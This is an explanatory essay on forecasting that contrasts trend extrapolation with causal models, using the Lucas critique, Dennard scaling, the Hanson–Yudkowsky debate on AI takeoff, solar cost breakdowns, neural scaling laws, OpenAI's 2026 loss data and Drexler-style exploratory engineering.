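*All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) describes Lucas's remedy as building models from "deep parameters", meaning people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. These are supposed to stay the same when policy changes, though, as the title suggests, not everyone agrees that they do.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested the Lucas critique in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* by comparing small models of the American economy on data from 1966 to 1997. A backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from their own recent values and interest rates. Two forward-looking models assumed that households and firms plan ahead and form rational expectations. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted policy. If the critique mattered in practice, the backward-looking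 equations should have shifted then, while the forward-looking ones should have stayed stable.

Instead, the backward-looking model was the more stable one. If nothing had changed, a shift as large as the one in the data would appear by chance 35 percent of the time in the backward-looking model, 0.15 percent of the time in a forward-looking model with more flexible errors, and far less than one time in a billion in the simpler forward-looking model. The forward-looking equations also fitted the data much worse. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, even the backward-looking model showed some instability around 1983, though much less than the forward-looking models.

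This doesn't vindicate the old Phillips curve. In the backward-looking model, the weights on the past four quarters of inflation add up to 0.98, so a rise in inflation feeds almost entirely into later inflation, much as in the table above. In effect, these weights built Friedman's point into the model without describing anybody's expectations. The policy changes between 1966 and 1997 may also have been too small to make the model fail. Estrella and Fuhrer stress that a model that held up through past changes may still fail after a larger one. But their result is evidence against the idea that a model is safe to extrapolate because it describes causes. The causes also have to be the right ones, and in the forward-looking models they apparently weren't.

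### Why chips stopped getting faster clocks

Every processor has a clock that sets how many steps it takes per second. In 1994 Intel sold a Pentium that ran at 100 megahertz, and by the end of 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, 38 times as fast, which is growth of about 44 percent a year. At that rate, desktop processors would have reached 144 gigahertz in 2014, but they ran at about 4 gigahertz that year.

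The growth had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974, now called Dennard scaling. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and cut its voltage by the same factor. The transistor then switches about 1.43 times as fast. The power it uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the new power is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of the old. The transistor takes up 0.49 of the old area as well. A square millimetre of chip therefore holds twice as many transistors, each running 43 percent faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

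This requires the voltage to keep falling. If it stays the same, the power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, which is about the same as before, but in half the area. The heat per square millimetre therefore doubles with each generation. After three generations it is eight times as high, which is more than an ordinary fan can remove.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a little current gets through even when it is off. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too, and each cut of roughly a tenth of a volt lets through about ten times as much current when the transistor is off. That ratio depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so making transistors smaller doesn't help. The leakage was negligible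 while thresholds were high, but by the mid-2000s it accounted for a large part of the power chips used, and chipmakers could no longer cut voltages as they had before.

In 1996 Intel expected a 2011 processor to have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. A Core i7 it sold in 2011 did have about a billion transistors, but its base speed was 3.4 gigahertz. Engineers could still make transistors smaller, so the number on a chip kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

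A chart from 2000 would not have shown that the clock-speed trend was weaker than the transistor-count trend. Someone who knew Dennard's rule could see that rising clock speeds depended on falling voltages, while rising transistor counts did not, and could then ask how much further voltages could fall. Knowing the causes made the break possible to foresee, but it was evidently not enough, because Intel's engineers understood them about as well as anyone and the company still got it wrong.

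### Yudkowsky's case for looking at causes

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a self-improving AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded system would do so at under 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Much of the exchange, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), was about when extrapolation is justified.

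Yudkowsky worried about extending a trend past a change in its causes. In the case of Moore's law, he did not object to extending the 2008 trend to 2015, but he did object to extending it past the point where superintelligent AI takes over the research. Human engineers had produced the trend, and all the data came from human brains running at the same speed. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that think a million times faster did the engineering. He declined to say by how much, or whether progress would still be exponential.

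A small calculation shows why he was right to decline. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes two years of engineers' thinking, and the engineers are programs that always run on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That can't happen, because somebody has to build the factories and physics limits computation. The model shows that progress would speed up, but it gives no believable estimate of how much.

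Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds and assigned a method to each. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue he wrote earlier that year, gives signs for telling the three kinds apart.

| Problem | Sign | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts are precisely predictable | People routinely predict results in advance with great precision | Strong inside view: calculate the outcome from the parts | The first Moon rocket |
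| Many past cases had similar causes | People have often done the same kind of task, and their predictions tend to be too optimistic | Outside view: expect the usual result | Writing a textbook |
| Something new, with different causes underneath | People can't agree on what it resembles | Weak inside view: picture the causes and draw only rough conclusions | Self-improving AI |

The "weak inside view" in the last row is his own term. It allows a conclusion such as "this should speed up", but only where the support strongly favors one side. He admitted he couldn't think of a historical case where it had conflicted with a surface extrapolation. The Phillips curve looks like one. Phelps and Friedman used people's expectations to predict that a lasting trade-off would disappear, without needing to say when or how fast, and they were right. But this is only one case, and economists remember it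 because the trend broke.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson rejected the choice between surface patterns and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning leaves out most details and keeps a few, and that which ones to keep depends on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for calculating the energy in a blow. Its colour is irrelevant to that calculation but central for somebody who wants to hang the hammer on a wall. So critics who call a comparison "surface" need to show that it leaves out something that matters for the forecast.

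Hanson drew his own comparisons from the economics of growth. He saw a series of jumps to faster growth, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thought another was likely within a century or so. The economy might then double every week to every month. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He considered it more than a line through four points because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the underlying ideas about innovation and growth against data. Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization, by contrast, were largely his own, and few others had applied them to anything.

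Hanson argued that inventing a mechanism is "way too easy", so a forecaster should test new ideas where data are plentiful and apply only those that pass to distant questions. As a caution, he cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. Engelbart's causal story was sound, and he foresaw much of modern computing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Hanson thought useful tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of users.

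Bias was also a concern, because people who plan a project in detail tend to be too optimistic about it, and start-ups with absurd sales forecasts have coherent stories to justify them. In a 2007 passage quoted by a commenter on *The Outside View's Domain*, Hanson wrote that overcoming bias is largely a matter of letting the outside view overrule the inside view. He repeats the point about testing in the later essay *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

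Yudkowsky answered that past data seldom test an idea as thoroughly as its users suppose. The record of Moore's law fits three explanations equally well: chips improve with time, with rising investment, or with the thinking that human researchers put in. These explanations give different predictions once the researchers run on the chips. He asked Hanson what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970, and which well-tested idea Hanson would use to answer.

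Hanson pointed to his own growth model, in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model made AI workers cheaper over time but never faster than people, and that it took Moore's law as given. Hanson replied that standard models combine the number of workers and their speed of thought into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly wrong for research, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. He seems to have been right on this point. Hanson's tested ideas came from economies in which nobody's thinking speed had ever changed, much as the statistician's line came from years in which expected inflation had never changed.

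### Who has to show what

Hanson held that Yudkowsky had to show why his analysis should be believed, which is a reasonable default. Some causes are always changing, so "things may be different this time" is true of every forecast and can't count against any particular one. AI Impacts also found that large jumps from one data point to the next are rare. Anyone who predicts a break in a trend should therefore be able to name a cause and give evidence that the trend depends on it and that it is changing.

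Once someone has identified a change in a trend's causes, anyone extrapolating the trend also has to defend an assumption about that change. Extending the clock-speed trend after voltages had stopped falling assumed that chips could shed the extra heat or that engineers would find another way to avoid it. Extending Moore's law into a period when AI does the research assumes that the speed of the researchers hardly matters. Either assumption could be true, but the old data can't support it, because the relevant cause never varied while people were collecting them.

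A forecast that replaces a discredited trend still needs its own support. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that Moore's law would keep its old pace once AIs were doing the research, and fairly good ones to expect a faster pace. His further claim, that one system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, needs additional premises about how easily AI systems can share their improvements and how soon the gains from each improvement shrink. The failure of an extrapolation isn't evidence for those premises, so Hanson was entitled to ask for evidence for each of them.

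## Explaining a trend by breaking it into its causes

Before claiming that a trend will break or continue, a forecaster should know what caused its slope. She can find out by combining trend extrapolation with a gears-level model. She starts from the measured curve, works out how much of the slope came from each cause, and asks how much more each cause can contribute.

### Why each doubling brings a similar saving

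The experience curve, or Wright's law, fits many products that have little in common. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive it from trial and error. In their model, a product's cost is the sum of the costs of its components. Changing one component affects the costs of d components, itself and d − 1 others that depend on it. Innovation repeats four steps:

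1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each component in the cluster.
4. Keep the redesign if the cluster's total cost falls, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose first that d is 1 and that a new cost is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. A component that costs 0.1 then has a 10 percent chance of improving on each attempt, because a tenth of the possible new costs are lower. When it costs 0.05, the chance is 5 percent. A successful redesign halves the cost on average, but successes get rarer as the cost falls. The average change per attempt is therefore

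dc/dt = −(c/2) × c = −c²/2,

and after many attempts c is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts halves the cost.

If two components have to change together and each costs 0.1, a redesign succeeds only when the two new costs add up to less than 0.2. The chance of that is 0.2²/2, or 2 percent. Once both costs have halved, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, a quarter of what it was. With d components, each halving of cost divides the chance of success by 2^d.

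| Components that change together | Chance of success at 0.1 each | Chance of success at 0.05 each | Cost after a doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% of before |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 71% of before |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.056% | 79% of before |

Cheap versions of a component may also be rarer than this. McNerney and colleagues let the chance that a random cost is below c be proportional to c^γ, so a larger γ means a component that is harder to improve. The cost of the whole product then follows

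c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

If γd is 3, cost falls about 20 percent with each doubling of attempts, which is typical of real technologies. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, this relationship is Wright's law. The total number of components affects how long the curve takes to reach its final slope, but not the slope itself.

In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others, and the hardest one matters most. A component can improve when engineers redesign any cluster that includes it, so its progress depends on the smallest such cluster. Suppose γ is 1 and engineers can change every component of a product alone except one, which they can only change together with three others. That component eventually makes up nearly all of the product's cost. The cost then falls by only 16 percent per doubling, in rare, large steps. A smooth cost curve is therefore some evidence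 that no single component dominates.

A good fit to an experience curve is weak support for the model, because the slope depends only on the product γd. A product with γ = 1 and d = 3 has the same curve as one with γ = 3 and d = 1, much as Wentworth's two gearboxes turned their wheels identically. Engineers record which parts depend on which in tables called design structure matrices, and McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing those with measured slopes, but nobody has a good independent measure of γ.

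The model also assumes that inventors try things at random and know no science. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this model and its predecessors for leaving out scientific knowledge. The model allows every component's cost to approach zero, so its curve never flattens. Finding where a real curve might flatten requires looking at a particular product.

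### What made solar modules cheaper

Solar modules cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. To explain the decline, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an equation for the cost, which in simplified form is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield).

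Yield is the share of production that is usable. The cost of silicon depends on its price, the thickness of the wafers and how much silicon the saws waste. Factory costs per module, such as labour and electricity, fall as plants grow. They are proportional to K^(−0.27), where K is the number of modules a plant makes in a year.

Dividing the decline among these causes takes some care because they multiply one another. Suppose a cost of $100 is the product of two factors, and both halve, so that it falls to $25. Whichever factor one counts first gets credit for $50, and the other gets $25. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by crediting each factor with

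average cost × ln(new value / old value),

where the average cost is the fall in cost divided by the fall in its logarithm. Here that is 75/ln 4, or about $54, and each factor gets credit for $37.50.

For modules, they calculated an average for each of the three kinds of cost, and for 1980 to 2001 these averages add up to about $12.30 per watt. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 percent over those years. The natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49, and multiplying it by $12.30 attributes about $6 of the $25 decline to efficiency. The table gives the share of the decline due to each cause.

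| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

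Costs fell about 9 percent a year in the first period and 11 percent in the second. On a logarithmic chart, the line gets slightly steeper, but it doesn't show that efficiency's share of the decline halved or that the share from larger plants more than quadrupled.

The last column is a poor guide for extending that line because it measures the decline in dollars, and $25 of the $28 decline came before 2001. On a logarithmic chart, the second period accounts for 40 percent of the decline. If the two periods are weighted by their shares of the logarithmic decline, larger plants and higher efficiency each explain about a fifth of it.

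Kavlak and colleagues also sorted the causes by type of activity. They credit research and development with 59 percent of the cost decline since 1980, economies of scale with 22 percent, and learning by doing (small improvements from routine manufacturing) with 7 percent. The sorting relies on judgement, since it counts all the efficiency gains as research, for example, but research stayed well ahead of learning when they tried other assignments. This matters for Wright's law, which people often explain by saying that workers and firms improve with practice. If production kept growing but research stopped, extrapolating the experience curve would underestimate the cost.

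### How much further each cause can go

Some of these causes have a clear limit. Yield was already 95 percent in 2012, so perfect manufacturing would have cut the cost by only another 5 percent. Silicon was 14 percent of the cost, so free silicon would have saved at most 14 percent. Larger wafers tend to lower the yield.

Manufacturing plants can keep growing, but each increase in size saves less. A tenfold larger plant cuts factory costs by 46 percent, and since these were 35 percent of the total in 2012, the module gets 16 percent cheaper. The next tenfold increase saves only about 10 percent, because factory costs are then a smaller share of the total. Efficiency is more valuable because it divides every other cost, so raising it by a quarter cuts the total by 20 percent. However, physics limits how far efficiency can rise.

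When one cause of a trend reaches its limit, the trend loses that cause's contribution and otherwise continues. Higher yield contributed less than one percentage point of the 11 percent yearly decline after 2001, so its end would barely show on a chart. Without larger plants, the decline would have been more than a third slower unless another cause had sped up, as happened when efficiency gains slowed after 2001.

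Kavlak and colleagues also calculated what would happen if yield became perfect, manufacturing plants grew tenfold and every other variable improved by 25 percent from its 2012 value. Modules would then cost 44 percent of their 2012 cost. If costs fall 10 percent a year, they reach that level in about eight years and drop to about 15 percent of the 2012 cost by 2030. Anyone who extends the trend to 2030 is therefore assuming larger improvements or causes outside the equation.

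The 25 percent figure is arbitrary, and a forecaster who can't think of further improvements hasn't shown that there are none. But with the breakdown, she can ask an engineer narrower questions, such as how thin a wafer can be.

### Scaling laws in AI

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40 percent.

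A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the model's size, data or computation grows. The usual one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data because text is partly unpredictable. The data term can act as a second floor. If a company runs out of new text, no increase in model size can bring the loss below E + B/D^β.

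Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that this formula has little theoretical support and often fits worse than a separate curve for size or data alone. They also warn that leaving out the floor can make the exponents look less than half their actual size.

According to the formula, steady growth in computation brings smaller and smaller improvements. For example, if each tenfold increase removes 30 percent of the loss above the floor, that loss falls from 1.00 to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. The successive gains are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15.

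Unlike the solar equation, the formula is a black-box model. Its exponents come from past training runs rather than from a mechanism, so a forecaster can't tell from the formula what would change them.

### Two explanations for the exponents

One explanation, which Sharma and Kaplan developed in 2020, starts from the dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways examples can differ. A model does better on a new example when it has learned about similar ones. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a square, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If larger models and datasets supply more points, and errors shrink as that distance shrinks, the loss follows a power law whose exponent is inversely proportional to d. This is the same arithmetic as in McNerney and colleagues' model, where halving the cost takes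 2^d times as many attempts.

The other explanation is that models learn separate skills, starting with the ones they need most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model that has learned the n most common skills fails only when it needs one of the rest, so its failure rate is proportional to 1/n^a. If a is 0.15, learning ten times as many skills cuts failures by 29 percent. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first.

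Both explanations produce power laws, so finding a power law doesn't favour either. Recent work has looked at the assumptions instead. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) lays out a chain of assumptions that leads from word frequencies to a scaling law. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived a scaling law from Zipf's law in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

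Barkeshli and colleagues, however, found scaling laws with data that had no such pattern. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking along the links at random, and trained small language models to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, so skewed frequencies are not necessary for a scaling law. They may still be the cause in language, because a random walk is much simpler to learn than language. Counting how often each step occurs is enough to give an excess loss proportional to 1/D.

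Predicting the exponent itself is a harder test, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the data term. Their derivation takes three steps:

1. The next word gets easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−u), where n is the number of preceding tokens.
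2. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them, as n^(−w). The noise in a dataset of D tokens is proportional to 1/√D, so the dataset reveals links only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2w)).
3. A model can use context only up to that distance, so its loss above the floor falls as D^(−u/(2w)).

Measurements on a collection of short stories gave u = 0.325 and w = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The loss curves of trained models agreed with both predictions, with no numbers adjusted to fit. Estimating u also required trained language models, so the predictions aren't completely independent of the models, but different model designs gave nearly the same value.

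The experiments tested links across only a few tens of tokens, while leading models process more than 100,000 at once. If the result holds at that scale, a forecaster could estimate an exponent from a sample of text before anyone trains a model on it. Cagnetta and colleagues also suggest that many model designs share the same exponent and differ only by a constant multiplier. If so, a better design would lower the loss once but would not make it fall faster afterwards.

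### The break in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

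*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain for METR (2026), fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

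Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in computation should have slowed the decline in loss. If the floor and the exponent stayed the same, effective compute (computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) must have grown more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale, because each further cut in loss takes a larger proportional increase than the last. An example with invented values uses a floor of 0.4, an exponent of 0.15 and a starting loss of 0.90. The old pace then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.35 in a year, and the new pace requires a factor of 12. On these numbers, the slow years look at least as odd as the fast one, since AI companies' computing was growing much faster than 35 percent a year.

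gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, offers an explanation for both. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research at once and had spare computing power to catch up with. This needs no change in the scaling law, and it implies that the steep decline will end when the backlog runs out.

Some later evidence fits it. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published its models' losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR found a less clear acceleration at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

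A change in training data could also steepen the curve. The test consists of code, so a model trained on more code should do better on it even if it doesn't get better at predicting other text. The skills explanation accounts for this easily, because coding skills would appear more often in the data, so models would learn them sooner. The dimension explanation works only if the new data covers code more densely or varies in fewer ways. Better data can have large effects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated that between 2019 and 2025 better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, they trained only small models and measured them on benchmark questions instead of loss.

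New algorithms could also steepen the relation between computation and loss, if their benefits grow with the amount of computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. That would steepen the relation by only about 11 percent, so many such techniques would have to arrive together for a large change. On Cagnetta and colleagues' account, a lasting change in the exponent would require text with different statistics or a new kind of model that learns from data differently.

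The measurements may also exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. It also raises a separate concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, each would be harder to predict, and a loss of 0.91 would become about 0.955 with no change in the model's ability. This could hide two years of progress at the old rate and make the slow period look flatter than it was. The post doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact.

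Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would separate several of these explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI used more computation. If they lie on a lower curve with the same exponent, better data or methods produced a one-time gain. Only a curve with a larger exponent would justify expecting faster progress from the same growth in computation.

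For now, the forecasts differ a great deal. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new pace but more than three years at the old one.

Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave out much of what determines capability. Techkoll reports that broad indexes of AI capability from Epoch AI and METR show no break like the one in OpenAI's losses. It also reports Kaplan's observation that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes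 Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

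## Judging what is physically possible

A forecaster can use physical laws to judge what is possible even when a technology has no record to extend. Gains in the efficiency of solar cells, for example, explained much of the fall in module costs, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any solar cell. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, and a cell on a roof is at about 300 K. No device can convert more than 1 − 300/5,800, or 95 percent, of the heat flowing between those temperatures into electricity.

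A solar cell made from a single material has a much lower efficiency limit, about 33 percent in ordinary sunlight. Light below a certain energy passes through the material, and light above it loses the excess as heat. Engineers reduce these losses by stacking several materials, each suited to different colours, and the best stacked cells have passed 45 percent under concentrated light. Anyone who calls something impossible therefore has to check whether the limit applies to every design or only to the familiar ones.

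### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, uses physical laws to show what future engineers could build, a method he calls exploratory engineering. It resembles the early stage of ordinary design, but nobody intends to manufacture the product. In the account of it that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes, the aim is to understand what later technology could do. The method has roughly five steps:

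1. Choose a capability, and use only laws that experiments have tested thoroughly.
2. Design a device simple enough for its performance to be calculable, even if nobody has the tools to make it.
3. Use pessimistic values wherever details are uncertain.
4. Check that the design still works with a wide safety margin.
5. Conclude that future engineers could do at least this well.

The result is a lower bound, since later engineers will probably find better designs. *Theoretical Applied Science*, a web page named after Drexler's other term for the method, gives wormholes as an example of what the restriction to tested laws excludes, because the physics behind them is too new. Long-range weather forecasting is also excluded, because it would need scientific discoveries, not just better engineering.

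Drexler's early work on solar sails is a simple example. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight pushes on a perfect mirror with about 9 millionths of a newton per square metre. Aluminium film 100 nanometres thick has a mass of 0.27 grams per square metre, so on its own it would accelerate at 0.034 m/s². If the film delivers only 90 percent of that push and the rest of the craft has three times the film's mass (both figures are invented), the craft still accelerates at 0.0076 m/s², gaining about 650 metres per second every day.

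That calculation assumes that somebody can make such thin film. According to McCray's *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (2015), Drexler made small pieces of metal film in an MIT laboratory, so at least part of that assumption had experimental support.

### The rocket equation

Drexler's model for exploratory engineering is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published a theory of rocket flight in 1903. In a passage that Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes, Drexler credits him with showing that rockets could take people beyond the Earth, long before anyone could build one large enough. The central result is

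v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at take-off and m₁ is its mass when the fuel runs out. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. Each extra 2.1 km/s therefore doubles the take-off mass, because the rocket also has to lift the fuel it will burn later.

A rocket needs about 9.4 km/s of velocity change to reach orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. If its exhaust velocity is 3 km/s, the ratio of take-off mass to final mass, m₀/m₁, is e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Only 4.4 percent of the take-off mass is then left when the fuel runs out. If tanks and engines make up 8 percent of the take-off mass, the rocket can't reach orbit even with no cargo.

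Two stages can reach orbit with equally heavy tanks and engines. Each stage supplies 4.7 km/s and finishes with 21 percent of its starting mass. After the first stage drops its own tanks and engines, 13 percent of the original mass remains for the second stage and its cargo. The cargo is 13 percent of that, or 1.7 percent of the original mass. The proof that a single stage fails is correct, but it doesn't apply to a rocket with two stages.

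Critics of space flight made mistakes of this sort for decades. The writer Arthur C. Clarke collected several in a 1962 essay, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible". Clarke replied that the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket burns it near the ground. If all 1,500 calories went into the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at 3.5 km/s. By the rocket equation, 24 kilograms at take-off could then send one kilogram away from the Earth, before counting tanks, engines and losses.

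### A million tons per pound

In 1941 J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, published a calculation that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons for each pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure for the technology of 1962 at very roughly one ton per pound. Clarke found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a path that wasted a great deal of energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket spent most of its fuel working against gravity.

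A rocket climbing straight up needs more fuel to gain a given speed if its acceleration is low, because gravity cancels part of its thrust for longer. If the thrust alone would accelerate it at a, it gains speed at only a − g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To gain speed v, it has to burn as much fuel as it would need to gain v × a/(a − g) without gravity. The next table applies this formula to a gain of 3 km/s with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, ignoring the weakening of gravity with height.

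| Acceleration from thrust | Speed the fuel must supply | Take-off mass for each ton left |
|---|---|---|
| 4g | 4 km/s | 3.8 tons |
| 2g | 6 km/s | 7.4 tons |
| 1.5g | 9 km/s | 20 tons |

The flight path matters as much. A rocket that leaves the Earth, lands on the Moon, takes off again and brakes with its engines on the way home needs a total velocity change of about 27 km/s, even without losses. If it brakes by friction with the Earth's atmosphere instead, it needs about 16 km/s, and its take-off mass falls by a factor of 42.

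Because the required mass grows exponentially with the required speed, a moderate error in speed becomes an enormous error in mass. A million tons per pound corresponds to a required speed of 21.4 times the exhaust speed, and one ton per pound corresponds to 7.6 times. Campbell's assumptions therefore overstated the required speed by a factor of less than three, but the mass by a factor of a million.

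Better figures were available. Clarke points out that the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published sound results through the Smithsonian Institution years earlier. The papers collected in Tsiolkovsky's *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947) cover both flight against gravity and the best angle of ascent. A few years after Campbell's paper, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported an estimate that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of fuel and oxygen to leave the Earth. That estimate is for a one-way trip, but it implies a total change in speed of only 4.4 times the exhaust speed.

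A correct calculation can also mislead people about what is worth building. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 percent fuel, and let his listeners conclude that it was impractical. He was right about the fuel, but three months later there was a five-ton atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later built a rocket of about 200 tons that could carry a bomb of that weight between continents.

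### Newcomb's scaling argument

Two years before the Wright brothers flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a flying machine could hardly carry a person. He imagined two machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger one weighs eight times as much (2³) but has only four times the wing area (2²), so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. He concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

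The geometry is right, but lift also depends on speed. It is proportional to

S × v²,

where S is the wing area and v is the speed through the air. The larger machine can support its weight by flying √2 times as fast, or 41 percent faster. If drag stays the same fraction of its weight, it also needs 41 percent more engine power per kilogram. Size is therefore a real disadvantage, as Newcomb thought, but a better engine can overcome it. Each square metre of a Boeing 747's wing supports about 100 times as much weight as the Wright brothers' did.

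Newcomb also assumed that a machine that could carry a man would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly meets the weight limit but is far too flexible. The Wright brothers didn't need a stiff sheet because they stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced the wings against each other with struts and wires.

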